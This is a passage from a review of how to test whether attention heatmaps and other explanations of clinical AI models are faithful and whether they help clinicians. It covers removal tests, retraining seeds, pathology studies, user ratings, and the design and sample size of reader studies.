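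The manipulated models kept using gender in at least two ways. Some, which could not mix information between words, learned larger vectors for the gender words, and these offset the small weights as in the example above. The BiLSTM instead passed the information to neighbouring words. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on pronouns to zero in a BiLSTM trained to identify gender, it still got over 99% of cases right. An auditor should therefore change the text rather than the weights, for example by replacing "Ms." with "Mr." throughout and counting how many predictions change.

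### Retraining from new random seeds

Training starts from random numbers, and retraining with a different seed can produce a model that predicts equally well but has different attention weights. The third test retrains the model with several seeds and compares the attention weights for the same case. It detects explanations that depend on the choice of seed.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the model with eight random seeds to measure how much the attention weights normally vary. The weights changed surprisingly little for short sentences from film reviews, but they varied widely for discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, even though only the seed had changed. This makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those summaries seem less remarkable, but it also weakens the case for showing the weights to a doctor.

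In *When Attention Fails*, the largest test of this kind, Yadav and Subbian (2025) trained 1,000 versions of an attention-based recurrent network on clinical time series to predict death and classify patients by severity. The weights for the same patient differed substantially between versions and did not consistently concentrate on the same measurements at the same times. They conclude that attention does not reliably explain clinical decisions based on such data.

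Their result is strong evidence of instability, but it does not show whether the weights are faithful. Measurements in intensive care carry overlapping information, so one version of the network might rely on blood pressure and another on the drugs that raise it. Each heatmap could then accurately show what its own model used. An evaluator would have to run a removal test on several of the retrained versions to find out. Even if they all passed, a hospital that regularly updates its model would have to warn clinicians that the highlighted reasons may change while the patient and the predicted risk stay the same.

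### Removing inputs

A removal test checks whether the highlighted inputs affect the prediction more than others do. It uses two measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the prediction when the evaluator removes the top-ranked inputs, and sufficiency is the fall when only those inputs remain:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{\text{without top}})$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_{\text{top only}})$$

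Here f(x) is the prediction for the full input. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Removing almost anything may change the prediction, so the evaluator repeats the test with random rankings and compares the scores.

In the three-part example, the output is 0.65. The evaluator removes only the top-ranked part each time, by setting its value to zero.

| Ranking | Top part | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
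|---|---|---|---|
| By attention weight | first | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Random, on average | any | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| By contribution | second | 0.49 | 0.16 |

The attention ranking does worse than chance on both measures. If a real display gave this result over many cases, its vendor should not claim that the display shows what the model used.

The method of removal can change the result. If the evaluator deletes the first part from the input, the softmax divides that part's weight between the other two, which then get 0.73 and 0.27, and the output rises from 0.65 to 1.73. Deleting a measurement may also leave a record unlike any in the training data, which could itself change the prediction. Evaluators should report how they removed inputs and use the same procedure for the random rankings.

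In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran removal tests on about 1,000 cases each for predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They trained three types of model for each task, two of them with attention. One of the explanation methods for the attention models multiplied the attention weights by their gradients and combined the results across the network. They scored each method by multiplying its comprehensiveness by one minus its sufficiency.

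Gradient-weighted attention beat random rankings in all six combinations of task and attention model. It beat integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, in four of the six and was about 15 times faster. It beat every other method in at least five. It was weakest on a transformer that predicted length of stay with an accuracy of only 0.24, compared with 0.58 for the other attention model.

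Several well-known methods did poorly. LIME and DeepLIFT, which passes differences in activation back through the network, each did worse than random rankings in three of nine combinations. SHAP never did worse than random rankings, but Fan and colleagues estimate that using it to explain all 137,778 cases in the mortality data would take 300 hours.

They also report that adding attention to a recurrent model does not harm its predictions. This is true for most of their measures, but F1 for ketoacidosis fell from 0.17 to 0.06. A developer who adds attention to get explanations should check whether the predictions get worse.

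Yadav and Subbian's study of 1,000 networks and Fan and colleagues' benchmark tested different things, though their results seem to conflict. Yadav and Subbian tested whether attention scores stay the same when the model is retrained. Fan and colleagues combined weights with gradients and tested whether the highlighted inputs affect the prediction of one trained model. They did not include raw weights in their comparison, so it doesn't support displaying them. They also don't report how gradient-weighted attention behaves under new seeds. For now, a developer of a clinical time-series model has good reason to prefer the gradient-weighted version and to run the retraining test on it.

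### Pathology heatmaps

Attention weights should reflect what the model used more closely in the standard attention model for slides than in a BiLSTM, because the slide model encodes each patch separately, without mixing patches before weighting them. However, the rest of the network can respond more strongly to some parts of the attention layer's output than to others. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) points out that patches with low attention can still contribute substantially to the prediction.

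A removal test supports this doubt. In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) took slides that a standard attention model had classified correctly and removed patches in order of attention, highest first. If the weights were faithful, the model's confidence should have fallen steadily, but it did not. Their own model, CAR-MIL, learns a second set of weights that stays close to the first but leads to a different prediction. When they removed patches in order of the difference between the two sets, its confidence fell smoothly. The improvement comes from this new kind of score, so a laboratory with a standard model cannot assume that its heatmap is equally faithful.

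Real slides rarely have labels showing which patches should count for or against a diagnosis, so Chraki and colleagues also built artificial bags of handwritten digits. In one task, a bag was positive if it contained two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so the role of every digit was known. They scored each method from 0 to 100 on how well it ranked the relevant digits above the rest.

| Method | Supporting evidence | Supporting and opposing evidence |
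|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Standard attention | 76.9 | 61.5 |
| Standard model, one digit at a time | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| CAR-MIL | 85.7 | 84.6 |

Standard attention was reasonably good at finding supporting evidence but did badly on opposing evidence, for which Chraki and colleagues had to treat a digit's low weight as evidence against the label. The third row comes from running the standard model on each digit alone, so a developer can recover much of the missing information without retraining the model.

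High classification accuracy does not guarantee an accurate attention map. On CAMELYON16, a public set of lymph-node slides, Chraki and colleagues report that a transformer called TransMIL separated slides with and without cancer almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 99.9 out of 100, but its attention scored only 28.2 for picking out the tumour patches. The standard attention model classified slightly less well, at 98.7, but scored 93.2 on tumour patches. TransMIL lets patches exchange information before it makes a prediction, so the mixing that Jain and Wallace suspected in text models may also contribute to its low patch score. The patch scores measure agreement with pathologists' outlines, which bears more on plausibility than on faithfulness.

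*xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) keeps the classifier but replaces the attention heatmap with one made by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the model's output and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer. The paper tests the method on three artificial settings and four sets of real slides. In one of its examples, the attention map neither explained a negative prediction nor distinguished the relevant areas.

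Statistical testing can answer the narrower question of whether a patch highlighted in a heatmap really differs from normal tissue. An ordinary significance test would be misleading because the model has already selected for unusual-looking patches. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this selection and for the choice of a similar normal patch as the comparison. On CAMELYON16 slides with large tumours, 57.0% of 1,962 high-attention patches differed significantly from normal tissue, compared with 3.7% of 297 on normal slides, which is close to the 5% expected by chance.

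More than two in five highlighted patches on the tumour slides therefore had no statistical support, either because they were normal or because the test was too weak to tell. This figure is useful to a laboratory that treats a bright patch as a possible tumour, but it does not measure whether the heatmap is faithful to what the model used. A model might base its diagnosis on a staining mark in healthy tissue, and a heatmap that highlighted the mark would be faithful whether or not the patch passed the test.

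Staining and scanners also differ between hospitals, so one site's results may not hold at another. For Grad-CAM heatmaps, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends removal tests, stability checks across sites and sanity checks. A common sanity check scrambles the model's learned parameters to see whether the heatmap changes. If it doesn't, the heatmap cannot be explaining what the model learned. These checks would also suit attention heatmaps.

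### What a pass permits

A display that beats random rankings and stays reasonably stable under retraining is ready for a study with users. The vendor can claim that the highlighted inputs affect the model's prediction, for the model version and kind of data tested, but not that clinicians will make better decisions. None of these tests measured decisions, and even a perfectly faithful heatmap may make a wrong prediction more persuasive.

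A display that fails the model tests can still be useful for directing attention to places worth checking. For example, the boxes in Djoumessi and colleagues' study might have sped up the ophthalmologists even if the model had used something else. A vendor would then have to describe such boxes as suggestions about where to look, not as explanations of the prediction. Users rated honest and manipulated weights 3.00 and 2.67, which suggests they are unlikely to notice the difference by themselves, so the developer needs to run the model tests first.

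## What user ratings and expert agreement can and cannot show

Experiments on users' decisions are slow and expensive, especially when the users are doctors, so developers often collect evidence that is easier to get first, or instead. They ask users how helpful or trustworthy a display seems and how hard the work felt, compare the highlights with experts' annotations, or test whether users can predict the model's output. Each of these measures can improve while users' decisions stay the same or get worse.

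### Ratings of helpfulness and workload

A helpfulness rating measures the user's opinion of a display, which depends on the display's appearance as well as its content. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, tested this with attention weights. They built an add-on for Epistemonikos, a platform that physicians use to find medical research. The transformer XLNet sorted articles by type, such as systematic review or randomised trial. Three versions of the add-on marked each word of the abstract by its attention weight, using a darker background, darker letters or a longer bar under the word. A fourth version showed plain text.

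Five medical experts from different specialties each labelled 200 articles. After each article, they rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the highlighted words and the model's predicted probability had been. The highlighted words scored poorly. For systematic reviews they averaged 2.58 with coloured backgrounds and 1.75 with bars, and for randomised trials 2.34 with darker letters and 1.62 with bars. Bars were rated lowest even though people judge lengths more accurately than shades. The predicted probability averaged above 4 for every type of article in every format. The model's average F1 was 0.97, so experts could usually accept its label when the probability was high, and they may have had little need for the highlights.

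The experts also completed the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. Higher scores mean more demand, effort or frustration, except on the performance scale, where they mean that users thought they did better.

| Format | Mental demand | Effort | Frustration | Own performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 49.7 | 27.8 | 61.6 |
| Coloured background | 37.2 | 42.4 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
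| Darker letters | 49.1 | 54.3 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 | 59.1 |

The experts found the work easiest with coloured backgrounds but thought they had done better with plain text, perhaps because the format was familiar. With only five people and standard deviations between 16 and 31 points, these rankings are uncertain. Carvallo and colleagues also do not report how accurately the experts labelled articles in each format, so the ratings cannot show which display led to the best decisions. Low reported workload cannot replace a measure of accuracy, because an expert who accepted every label without reading the abstract would report very little effort and repeat all of the model's mistakes.

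Attention highlights also did badly compared with other explanations. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025) surveyed 32 clinicians, 78% of them nurses, about a model that reads intensive-care admission notes and predicts whether the patient will die in hospital. Every clinician saw one example each of attention highlights, LIME highlights, similar past patients and reasons written by GPT-4. Fifteen preferred the written reasons and 12 preferred LIME, but nobody ranked attention first. Twenty-one said the attention highlights had little relevance to the outcome, and several disliked seeing words such as "of" and "with" highlighted.

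These complaints are about plausibility, and a highlighted "of" may still have affected the prediction. The written reasons can sound plausible without reflecting what drove the prediction. GPT-4 listed its top three reasons for and against the predicted outcome using the note, but had no information about how the other model had reached its answer. It could presumably write equally fluent reasons for a wrong prediction. Eighteen clinicians agreed that the written reasons increased their confidence, but they made no decisions in the survey, so Hou and Wang could not check whether that confidence was justified.

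### Ratings of trust

Trust may depend more on how a system is presented than on its accuracy. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 scenarios involving clinical AI. Explainability had an estimated effect on trust of 0.63, similar to the effects of a familiar interface (0.71) and consensus in the team (0.64). Stated accuracy had an effect of only 0.10. Participants read descriptions rather than using a system, and the size of each effect depends on how much the scenarios varied that feature. Still, the gap suggests a vendor could gain more trust by adding an explanation than by making the model more accurate.

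Health professionals give a different answer when asked directly. In a questionnaire by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, in *Towards HCXAI*, 41 health professionals ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in their trust. The two results are compatible, since people may believe they care most about evidence and still respond more strongly to a system that seems familiar and understandable.

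The wording and timing of questions also affect what ratings can show. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the item "I trust the system as it provides interpretations of the results", which a clinician who trusts the system for another reason cannot answer properly. In a breast-cancer study, *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), trust rose after participants used the system, whichever version they saw, and the level of explanation made no significant difference. A developer who measured trust only before and after use would have attributed the rise to the explanation, when it may have come from familiarity.

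Doctors' trust in an explanation may also depend more on how plausible it is than on how faithful it is. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), doctors tended to base their trust on whether an explanation agreed with medical knowledge, whereas students without medical training tended to use a score for its faithfulness. Greater trust can lead doctors to follow bad advice as well as good. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises clinical experiments in which almost every type of explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave AI advice, but did not necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect.

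### Agreement with experts

Researchers can also compare a display with experts' annotations. In pathology, they can count how many of the K patches with the most attention lie inside a tumour that an expert has outlined:

$$\text{localisation score}=\frac{\text{top }K\text{ patches inside the tumour}}{K}$$

*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* reports a score of 0.871 for its own model and 0.760 for standard attention on CAMELYON16, with K set to 20. Such scores should be compared with chance, because randomly chosen patches would score about 0.80 if a tumour filled 80% of the tissue.

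Experts may disagree with each other. In the same study, three pathologists chose the five most important visual features in each slide's top patches, and pairs of them shared only 48% to 65% of their choices on average. A model that matched one pathologist perfectly would therefore seem quite poor to another.

Agreement would be most useful if it indicated which predictions to believe. Kobayashi, Takamizawa and colleagues tested this in *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?* (2023), using a transformer that predicts whether rectal cancer has spread to the pelvic lymph nodes. The model used MRI scans and 18 clinical variables, and its maps combined attention with gradients. Three specialists, who did not know the patients' outcomes, reviewed the maps for 100 test patients. They judged attention to be mainly on the lymph-node area in 18% of scans and mainly elsewhere in 38%.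 They also ranked the clinical variables by relevance, and the average correlation with the attention ranking was only 0.11.

Neither kind of agreement had a significant relationship with whether the prediction was correct, with correlations of 0.03 for the scans and −0.03 for the clinical variables. Kobayashi and colleagues then trained two simple models to estimate the chance that a prediction was wrong:

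$$u_1=1-p(\text{correct}\mid\sigma)$$

$$u_2=1-p(\text{correct}\mid\sigma,\alpha_{\text{image}},\alpha_{\text{table}})$$

Here σ is how much the predicted probability varied across shifted and flipped copies of the scan, and the two α terms are the agreement scores for the scan and the clinical variables. A good estimate is high when the prediction is wrong, so it should have a strong negative correlation with correctness. The correlation was −0.30 without the agreement scores and −0.28 with them.

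The agreement scores also made it harder to pick out reliable predictions. Among the 20 patients with the lowest uncertainty according to σ alone, the model's area under the curve was 0.97, compared with 0.68 for all 100. When the estimate included agreement, no group exceeded 0.79. A physician therefore had no good reason to feel reassured when this model's map highlighted the lymph nodes. Agreement might be more informative for a better model, because these groups were small, Kobayashi and colleagues trained the uncertainty estimates on only 60 patients, and the model was right for only 60% of the test patients.

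The three pathologists who chose visual features provide weak evidence in the other direction. They also saw four slides that the model had misclassified, and for each slide at least two of them were unsure about the prediction after looking at the top patches. This is promising, but four slides are very few, and no comparison group saw the predictions without the patches.

### Predicting the model's output

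Simulatability is how accurately people can predict a model's output with the help of its explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered input.

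A participant succeeds by predicting the model's output, even if that output is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations of bird recognition, therefore scored these predictions separately from whether participants identified the right bird. The test also needs a condition without explanations, because an expert can often predict an accurate model's output by solving the task.

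Some researchers save time by replacing the participants with a second model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one such model with explanations and another without, and uses the difference between them to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models in this role can bypass the explanations. Their scores may then be a poor measure of how the explanations would help a person.

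People who become better at predicting a model may not make better decisions with it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear regression. The model used either two or eight features, and some participants saw its coefficients while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without coefficients, although participants would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

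The coefficients were a perfectly faithful explanation because they were the model, but seeing them made people worse at correcting a large error. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see this coefficient stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

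In a later experiment, a message pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the difference, which suggests that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd layout. The participants were not property professionals, and experts looking at attention weights might react differently. Evaluators should still include some obvious model errors in any study and check whether the explanation makes users miss them.

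### Preferences and decisions

A prediction task can even reverse users' preferences. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content exceeded a threshold. Its explanations were either four similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation.

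| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

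People who made the decision themselves preferred the ingredient list, but they were less able to reject wrong advice when they had it. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people have to study the explanation to do the prediction task, but can skip it and accept the recommendation when making a decision. Trust and accuracy have also diverged in studies of melanoma diagnosis.

Overall accuracy differed only slightly. The AI was right 75% of the time, so the table implies that people made about 74% of decisions correctly with similar plates and 73% with ingredient lists. The choice of explanation would matter more if the AI made more mistakes, or if following a mistake did serious harm. Ratings were not always misleading. Compared with a recommendation alone, explanations raised both trust, from 3.17 to 3.56, and accuracy, from 68% to 74%.

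Interviews can also distort preferences. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while making the same decisions, eight preferred the similar plates. Talking may have made them examine the explanations more carefully.

### Good uses of ratings

Developers can use ratings to find faults in an interface quickly. The low scores for bars in Carvallo and colleagues' study are a good reason to try another format, and the complaints about "of" and "with" are a reason to reconsider which words to highlight. A developer who hides such words should repeat the removal tests, because the new display omits words the model may have used.

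Ratings also help to predict adoption. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust accounted for up to 24% of the variation in how much they relied on the AI. It also cites a study in which 63 surgeons and physicians found explanations designed for clinicians more acceptable and usable than raw SHAP charts. A hospital can use such results to estimate whether staff will consult a display, but it would still have to measure whether they rely on the right advice.

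Researchers can use ratings and short trials to rule out designs that users misread or find exhausting before paying for a full experiment. Low ratings of trust or understanding are a weaker reason to drop a design. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment with 272 participants, who made better decisions when shown how the AI had performed on similar past cases but did not report understanding it any better.

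## Designing a study that isolates the effect of the explanation

A controlled study can measure whether an explanation changes people's decisions if the explanation is the only difference between the conditions it compares. In experiments with fraud analysts, researchers reached a different conclusion about explanations when they changed the study design.

### Which conditions to compare

A full study has four conditions, or arms: users decide unaided, with the prediction alone, with the prediction and its explanation, or with the prediction and a placebo explanation, which looks real but has nothing to do with the case. Suppose doctors reading scans are right 70% of the time unaided, 80% with the prediction alone, 81% with the placebo and 83% with the real explanation.

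| Comparison | Gain in points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone against unaided | 10 | The prediction |
| Real explanation against prediction alone | 3 | Adding the explanation |
| Placebo against prediction alone | 1 | Showing something that looks like an explanation |
| Real explanation against placebo | 2 | The content of the explanation |
| Real explanation against unaided | 13 | Prediction and explanation together |

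A vendor that compared "AI with explanation" with "no AI" would report the 13 points, although adding the explanation brought only 3 of them.

Comparing unaided people only with people who see both an AI's answer and an explanation can make the explanation look useful when the gain came from the answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to answer each of a set of visual puzzles three times: unaided, after seeing the AI's answer, and after also seeing an explanation. Accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% and then to 48.8%. The first and last figures suggest a gain of 11.8 points for "AI with explanation", but the explanation did not improve accuracy, although it did make people more confident.

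Medical device studies usually compare clinicians' performance with and without the whole AI system. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US regulator's guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in radiology images, recommends reading without the software as the usual control. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also describes two arms, with and without AI, as typical. This design suits a regulator who has to judge a whole product, but a developer who claims that the heatmap helps also needs an arm in which clinicians see only the prediction.

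The predictions should also be identical in every arm. In a second puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues used one model for the arm with heatmaps and a mixture of two models for the prediction-only arm. Both arms had six correct predictions and four wrong ones, but one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot than the other's.

The unaided arm shows whether the prediction itself helps people. In a study by Cohen and colleagues, people answered 48.5% of logic questions from a law school entrance exam correctly when they saw only the AI's answer, and 72.5% when they also saw its written reasoning. The reasoning clearly helped, but nobody answered unaided, so we can't tell whether the answer alone helped or harmed their accuracy. The gain also may not carry over to attention weights, because a written argument can supply a step the reader missed, while a heatmap only points to parts of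 the input.

A study can include an unaided condition without recruiting extra participants. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians each reviewed four cases and received AI advice on all but one, chosen at random. However, advice on earlier cases may affect how a clinician handles the unaided one.

### Placebo explanations

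Placebo explanations are most useful when the outcome is a rating. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and Krémer gave 30 people a nutrition recommender with no explanation, a real explanation or an explanation that contained no information. The empty explanations produced a similar level of trust to the real ones. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation that is not obviously false will raise satisfaction, so comparing an explanation with no explanation is too easy a test.

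Accuracy can respond to placebos too, as it did to the random-word heatmaps in the hotel-review experiment.

The simplest placebo for an attention display is a heatmap from another case. Researchers should swap maps between cases with the same prediction and similar anatomy, because a bright patch outside the body would reveal the swap. They should use only past cases, where a misleading map cannot harm a patient.

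A placebo explanation, such as a shuffled heatmap, may itself change whether users follow a prediction. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people guessed whether songs had won the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer of them followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. If a shuffled heatmap makes users reject good predictions, the real heatmap will look valuable by comparison even if it adds nothing. Researchers should therefore keep the prediction-only arm as the main comparison and use the placebo to find out why an explanation worked.

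### Participants

Participants should resemble the people who will use the system, but professionals are hard to recruit. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, Zhao, Packer and colleagues reviewed 34 reader studies, in which professionals judge a fixed set of cases under different conditions. The median study had 5.5 readers and the largest had 18. By contrast, *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 14,789 decisions by 1,277 people who judged whether a person or an AI had written a text.

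Large samples of laypeople suit general questions about format and are a cheap way to find problems before a study with experts. However, they are poor predictors of how experts will use a display, because doctors and laypeople may trust an explanation for different reasons.

Participants may also ignore the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) hid an instruction inside an explanation to check whether people were reading. Of those who saw the explanation, 87% missed the instruction. Carelessness alone doesn't account for this, since they did about as well on the task as people in an earlier laboratory session. The AI had also agreed with their first answer in all of these trials, so they had little reason to read on. Researchers should record how long participants keep the explanation open, because an unread explanation needs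 a different remedy from one that people read and find unhelpful.

### Cases and wrong predictions

Consecutive cases from ordinary practice are the most realistic, but if one patient in 200 has cancer, a set of 200 scans will contain about one cancer. The FDA therefore accepts sets with extra cases of disease, and "stress tests" with unusually difficult cases, but warns that both are likely to change how readers perform. In the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, cancer cases made up 49.3% of the set on average. Readers who know that a set contains extra cancers may report more cancers than they would at work. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, readers knew that cancers had been added but not how many.

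The study also needs enough wrong predictions to show whether the explanation helps users catch them. If a model is right 95% of the time, 50 cases will contain only two or three errors, which is too few. Including more cases the model gets wrong solves this problem but can reverse the overall result.

Suppose an explanation raises users' accuracy by 4 points when the model is right and lowers it by 10 when the model is wrong. The overall effect depends on how often the model errs:

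$$\text{5\% errors: } 0.95\times4-0.05\times10=+3.3$$

$$\text{40\% errors: } 0.60\times4-0.40\times10=-1.6$$

Researchers who add wrong predictions to a study should report results separately for right and wrong predictions, then recalculate the overall result using the model's normal error rate. The recalculated result is approximate, because people who see many mistakes may become more sceptical of the model. Formulas that measure reliance also start from the separate results.

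Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, drew 20 cases at random for each participant, so the AI's accuracy varied from person to person. With this design, the result doesn't depend on one artificial error rate, but some participants may see very few errors.

The study should preferably use errors the model actually made. In their first round, Spillner and colleagues chose which predictions would be wrong and then produced explanations to match. Genuine errors might come with stranger explanations that are easier to notice. Planted faults are useful for a narrower purpose, such as testing whether people notice bad explanations, as one experiment on insulin advice did.

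### Judging before or after seeing the model

If users record their own judgement before the prediction appears, researchers can see who changed their answer and whether the new answer was right. Spillner and colleagues found that first answers were right 65.5% of the time and final answers 72.3%. However, answering first can itself change behaviour. In earlier experiments that Spillner and colleagues cite, people who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI or relied on it less when it was wrong.

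The order should therefore match how people will use the product. The FDA recommends an unaided reading followed immediately by an aided one for software that serves as a second reader, and separate sessions for software that is available throughout the reading.

If a study shows the prediction before the explanation, users get an extra chance to reconsider when the explanation appears. A control group should therefore get the same chance without the explanation.

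### Crossover or parallel groups

In a parallel design, each user works in only one arm, so nothing carries over between conditions, but differences in skill between the groups add noise. In a crossover design, each user works both with and without the explanation, which removes most of that noise.

Readers who see the same cases twice may remember them. Half of the readers should therefore start with the explanation and half without it, with a break, or washout, between sessions. The FDA recommends at least four weeks. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, examined 68 radiology experiments that were open to this bias and found a median gap of only 14 days. In 14 of the experiments, every reader saw the conditions in the same order. Haygood and colleagues cite a study in which a gap of 50 days removed all conscious memory of the images.

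The washout period in a crossover study does not remove what readers have learned. If a radiologist learns from heatmaps to check a part of the lung she had neglected, she may keep checking it after the heatmaps are gone, and the study will underestimate their value. Parallel groups are safer when researchers expect this kind of learning.

Some researchers randomise every decision, showing the aid for one case and hiding it for the next. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, prove that this gives a biased estimate of the effect of full deployment if outcomes steadily improve or worsen with exposure. They divide the effect after t decisions into two parts:

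$$\tau_t=\delta_t+\Delta_t$$

Here δ is the effect of receiving help for the first time, and Δ is the change in that effect as people get used to the help. An explanation might add 4 points at first, but this gain could shrink by 3 points, to 1, as users stop reading it. A short study would report a gain close to 4. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials, and only 51 dealt with such changes.

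One study design gives some people a decision aid throughout, gives others none, and has the rest start or stop using it at different times. This shows whether people decide worse after losing the aid than if they had never had it. To study an explanation this way, researchers would show everyone the prediction and vary only the explanation. The design needs at least twice as many people as time points, so it suits large trials better than small reader studies.

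### Time, pay and training

Unlimited time gives an explanation the best chance to help, because users can study it properly. A realistic time limit shows whether it still helps on a busy ward. The measured time should include reading the explanation. Marusich and colleagues displayed explanations word by word to encourage reading and started timing only when the text was complete. This is reasonable for studying accuracy, but in a test of a product that claims to save time, it would understate how long users take.

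Paying participants can encourage effort. Cohen and colleagues paid people according to how many puzzles they solved, while Marusich and colleagues paid everyone $5. A medical study should tie pay to the agreed scores for each kind of mistake, not to the number of correct answers.

Petrick and colleagues recommend training readers before the test so that they aren't still learning the system during it. Both groups need equal practice with the prediction, or a difference between them could come from the training. Feedback after each case helps people learn when to trust a model, but doctors often wait weeks for the true diagnosis or never learn it. Spillner and colleagues withheld feedback so that it would not influence trust.

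### How many readers a study needs

Suppose users are right 80% of the time with the prediction alone and the explanation is expected to raise this to 83%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the gain (the study's power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of independent decisions per arm is

$$n=\frac{(1.960+0.842)^2\,[0.80\times0.20+0.83\times0.17]}{(0.83-0.80)^2}\approx 2{,}626$$

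The values 1.960 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power.

Decisions by the same reader are not independent, because a good reader tends to be right on many cases. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation that comes from differences between readers. If it is 0.05 and each reader judges 50 cases, the required number grows by the design effect:

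$$1+(50-1)\times0.05=3.45$$

Each arm then needs about 9,000 decisions, or 181 readers. Two arms need 362 readers in total, twenty times as many as the largest study in the review by Zhao and colleagues had.

A crossover design needs far fewer readers. Suppose each reader judges 25 cases with the explanation and 25 different ones without it, and the researchers swap the two sets between readers. A reader's general skill then affects both conditions equally and cancels out. The design effect falls to 0.95, and about 100 readers are enough. If the explanation helps some readers more than others, so that accuracy in the two conditions correlates at 0.8 across readers, the study needs about 126 readers.

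These figures assume a large supply of cases. If all readers judge the same 50, the result may depend on which 50 the researchers chose. For example, if the explanation's true effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of 15 points, the study needs about 200 cases to detect a 3-point gain, even with unlimited readers. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) presents free software for planning such studies.

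The analysis must also allow for differences between both readers and cases. A common choice is a mixed-effects model:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}_{ij})=\beta_0+\beta_1E_{ij}+u_i+v_j$$

E is 1 if reader i saw the explanation for case j and 0 otherwise, so β₁ measures the explanation's effect. The term u is the reader's skill, and v is how easy the case is. The logit converts a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit.

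### What a null result means

With 20 readers per arm and 50 cases each, a study would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the 3-point gain. Even if both arms scored the same, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 6, so the study could not show that the explanation is useless.

Larger experiments can also miss small effects. Marusich and colleagues compared predictions alone with three styles of written explanation, with 80 people per arm making 20 decisions each. They found no significant difference in accuracy. If participants were right about 70% of the time and the intraclass correlation was 0.05, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 percentage points between two arms.

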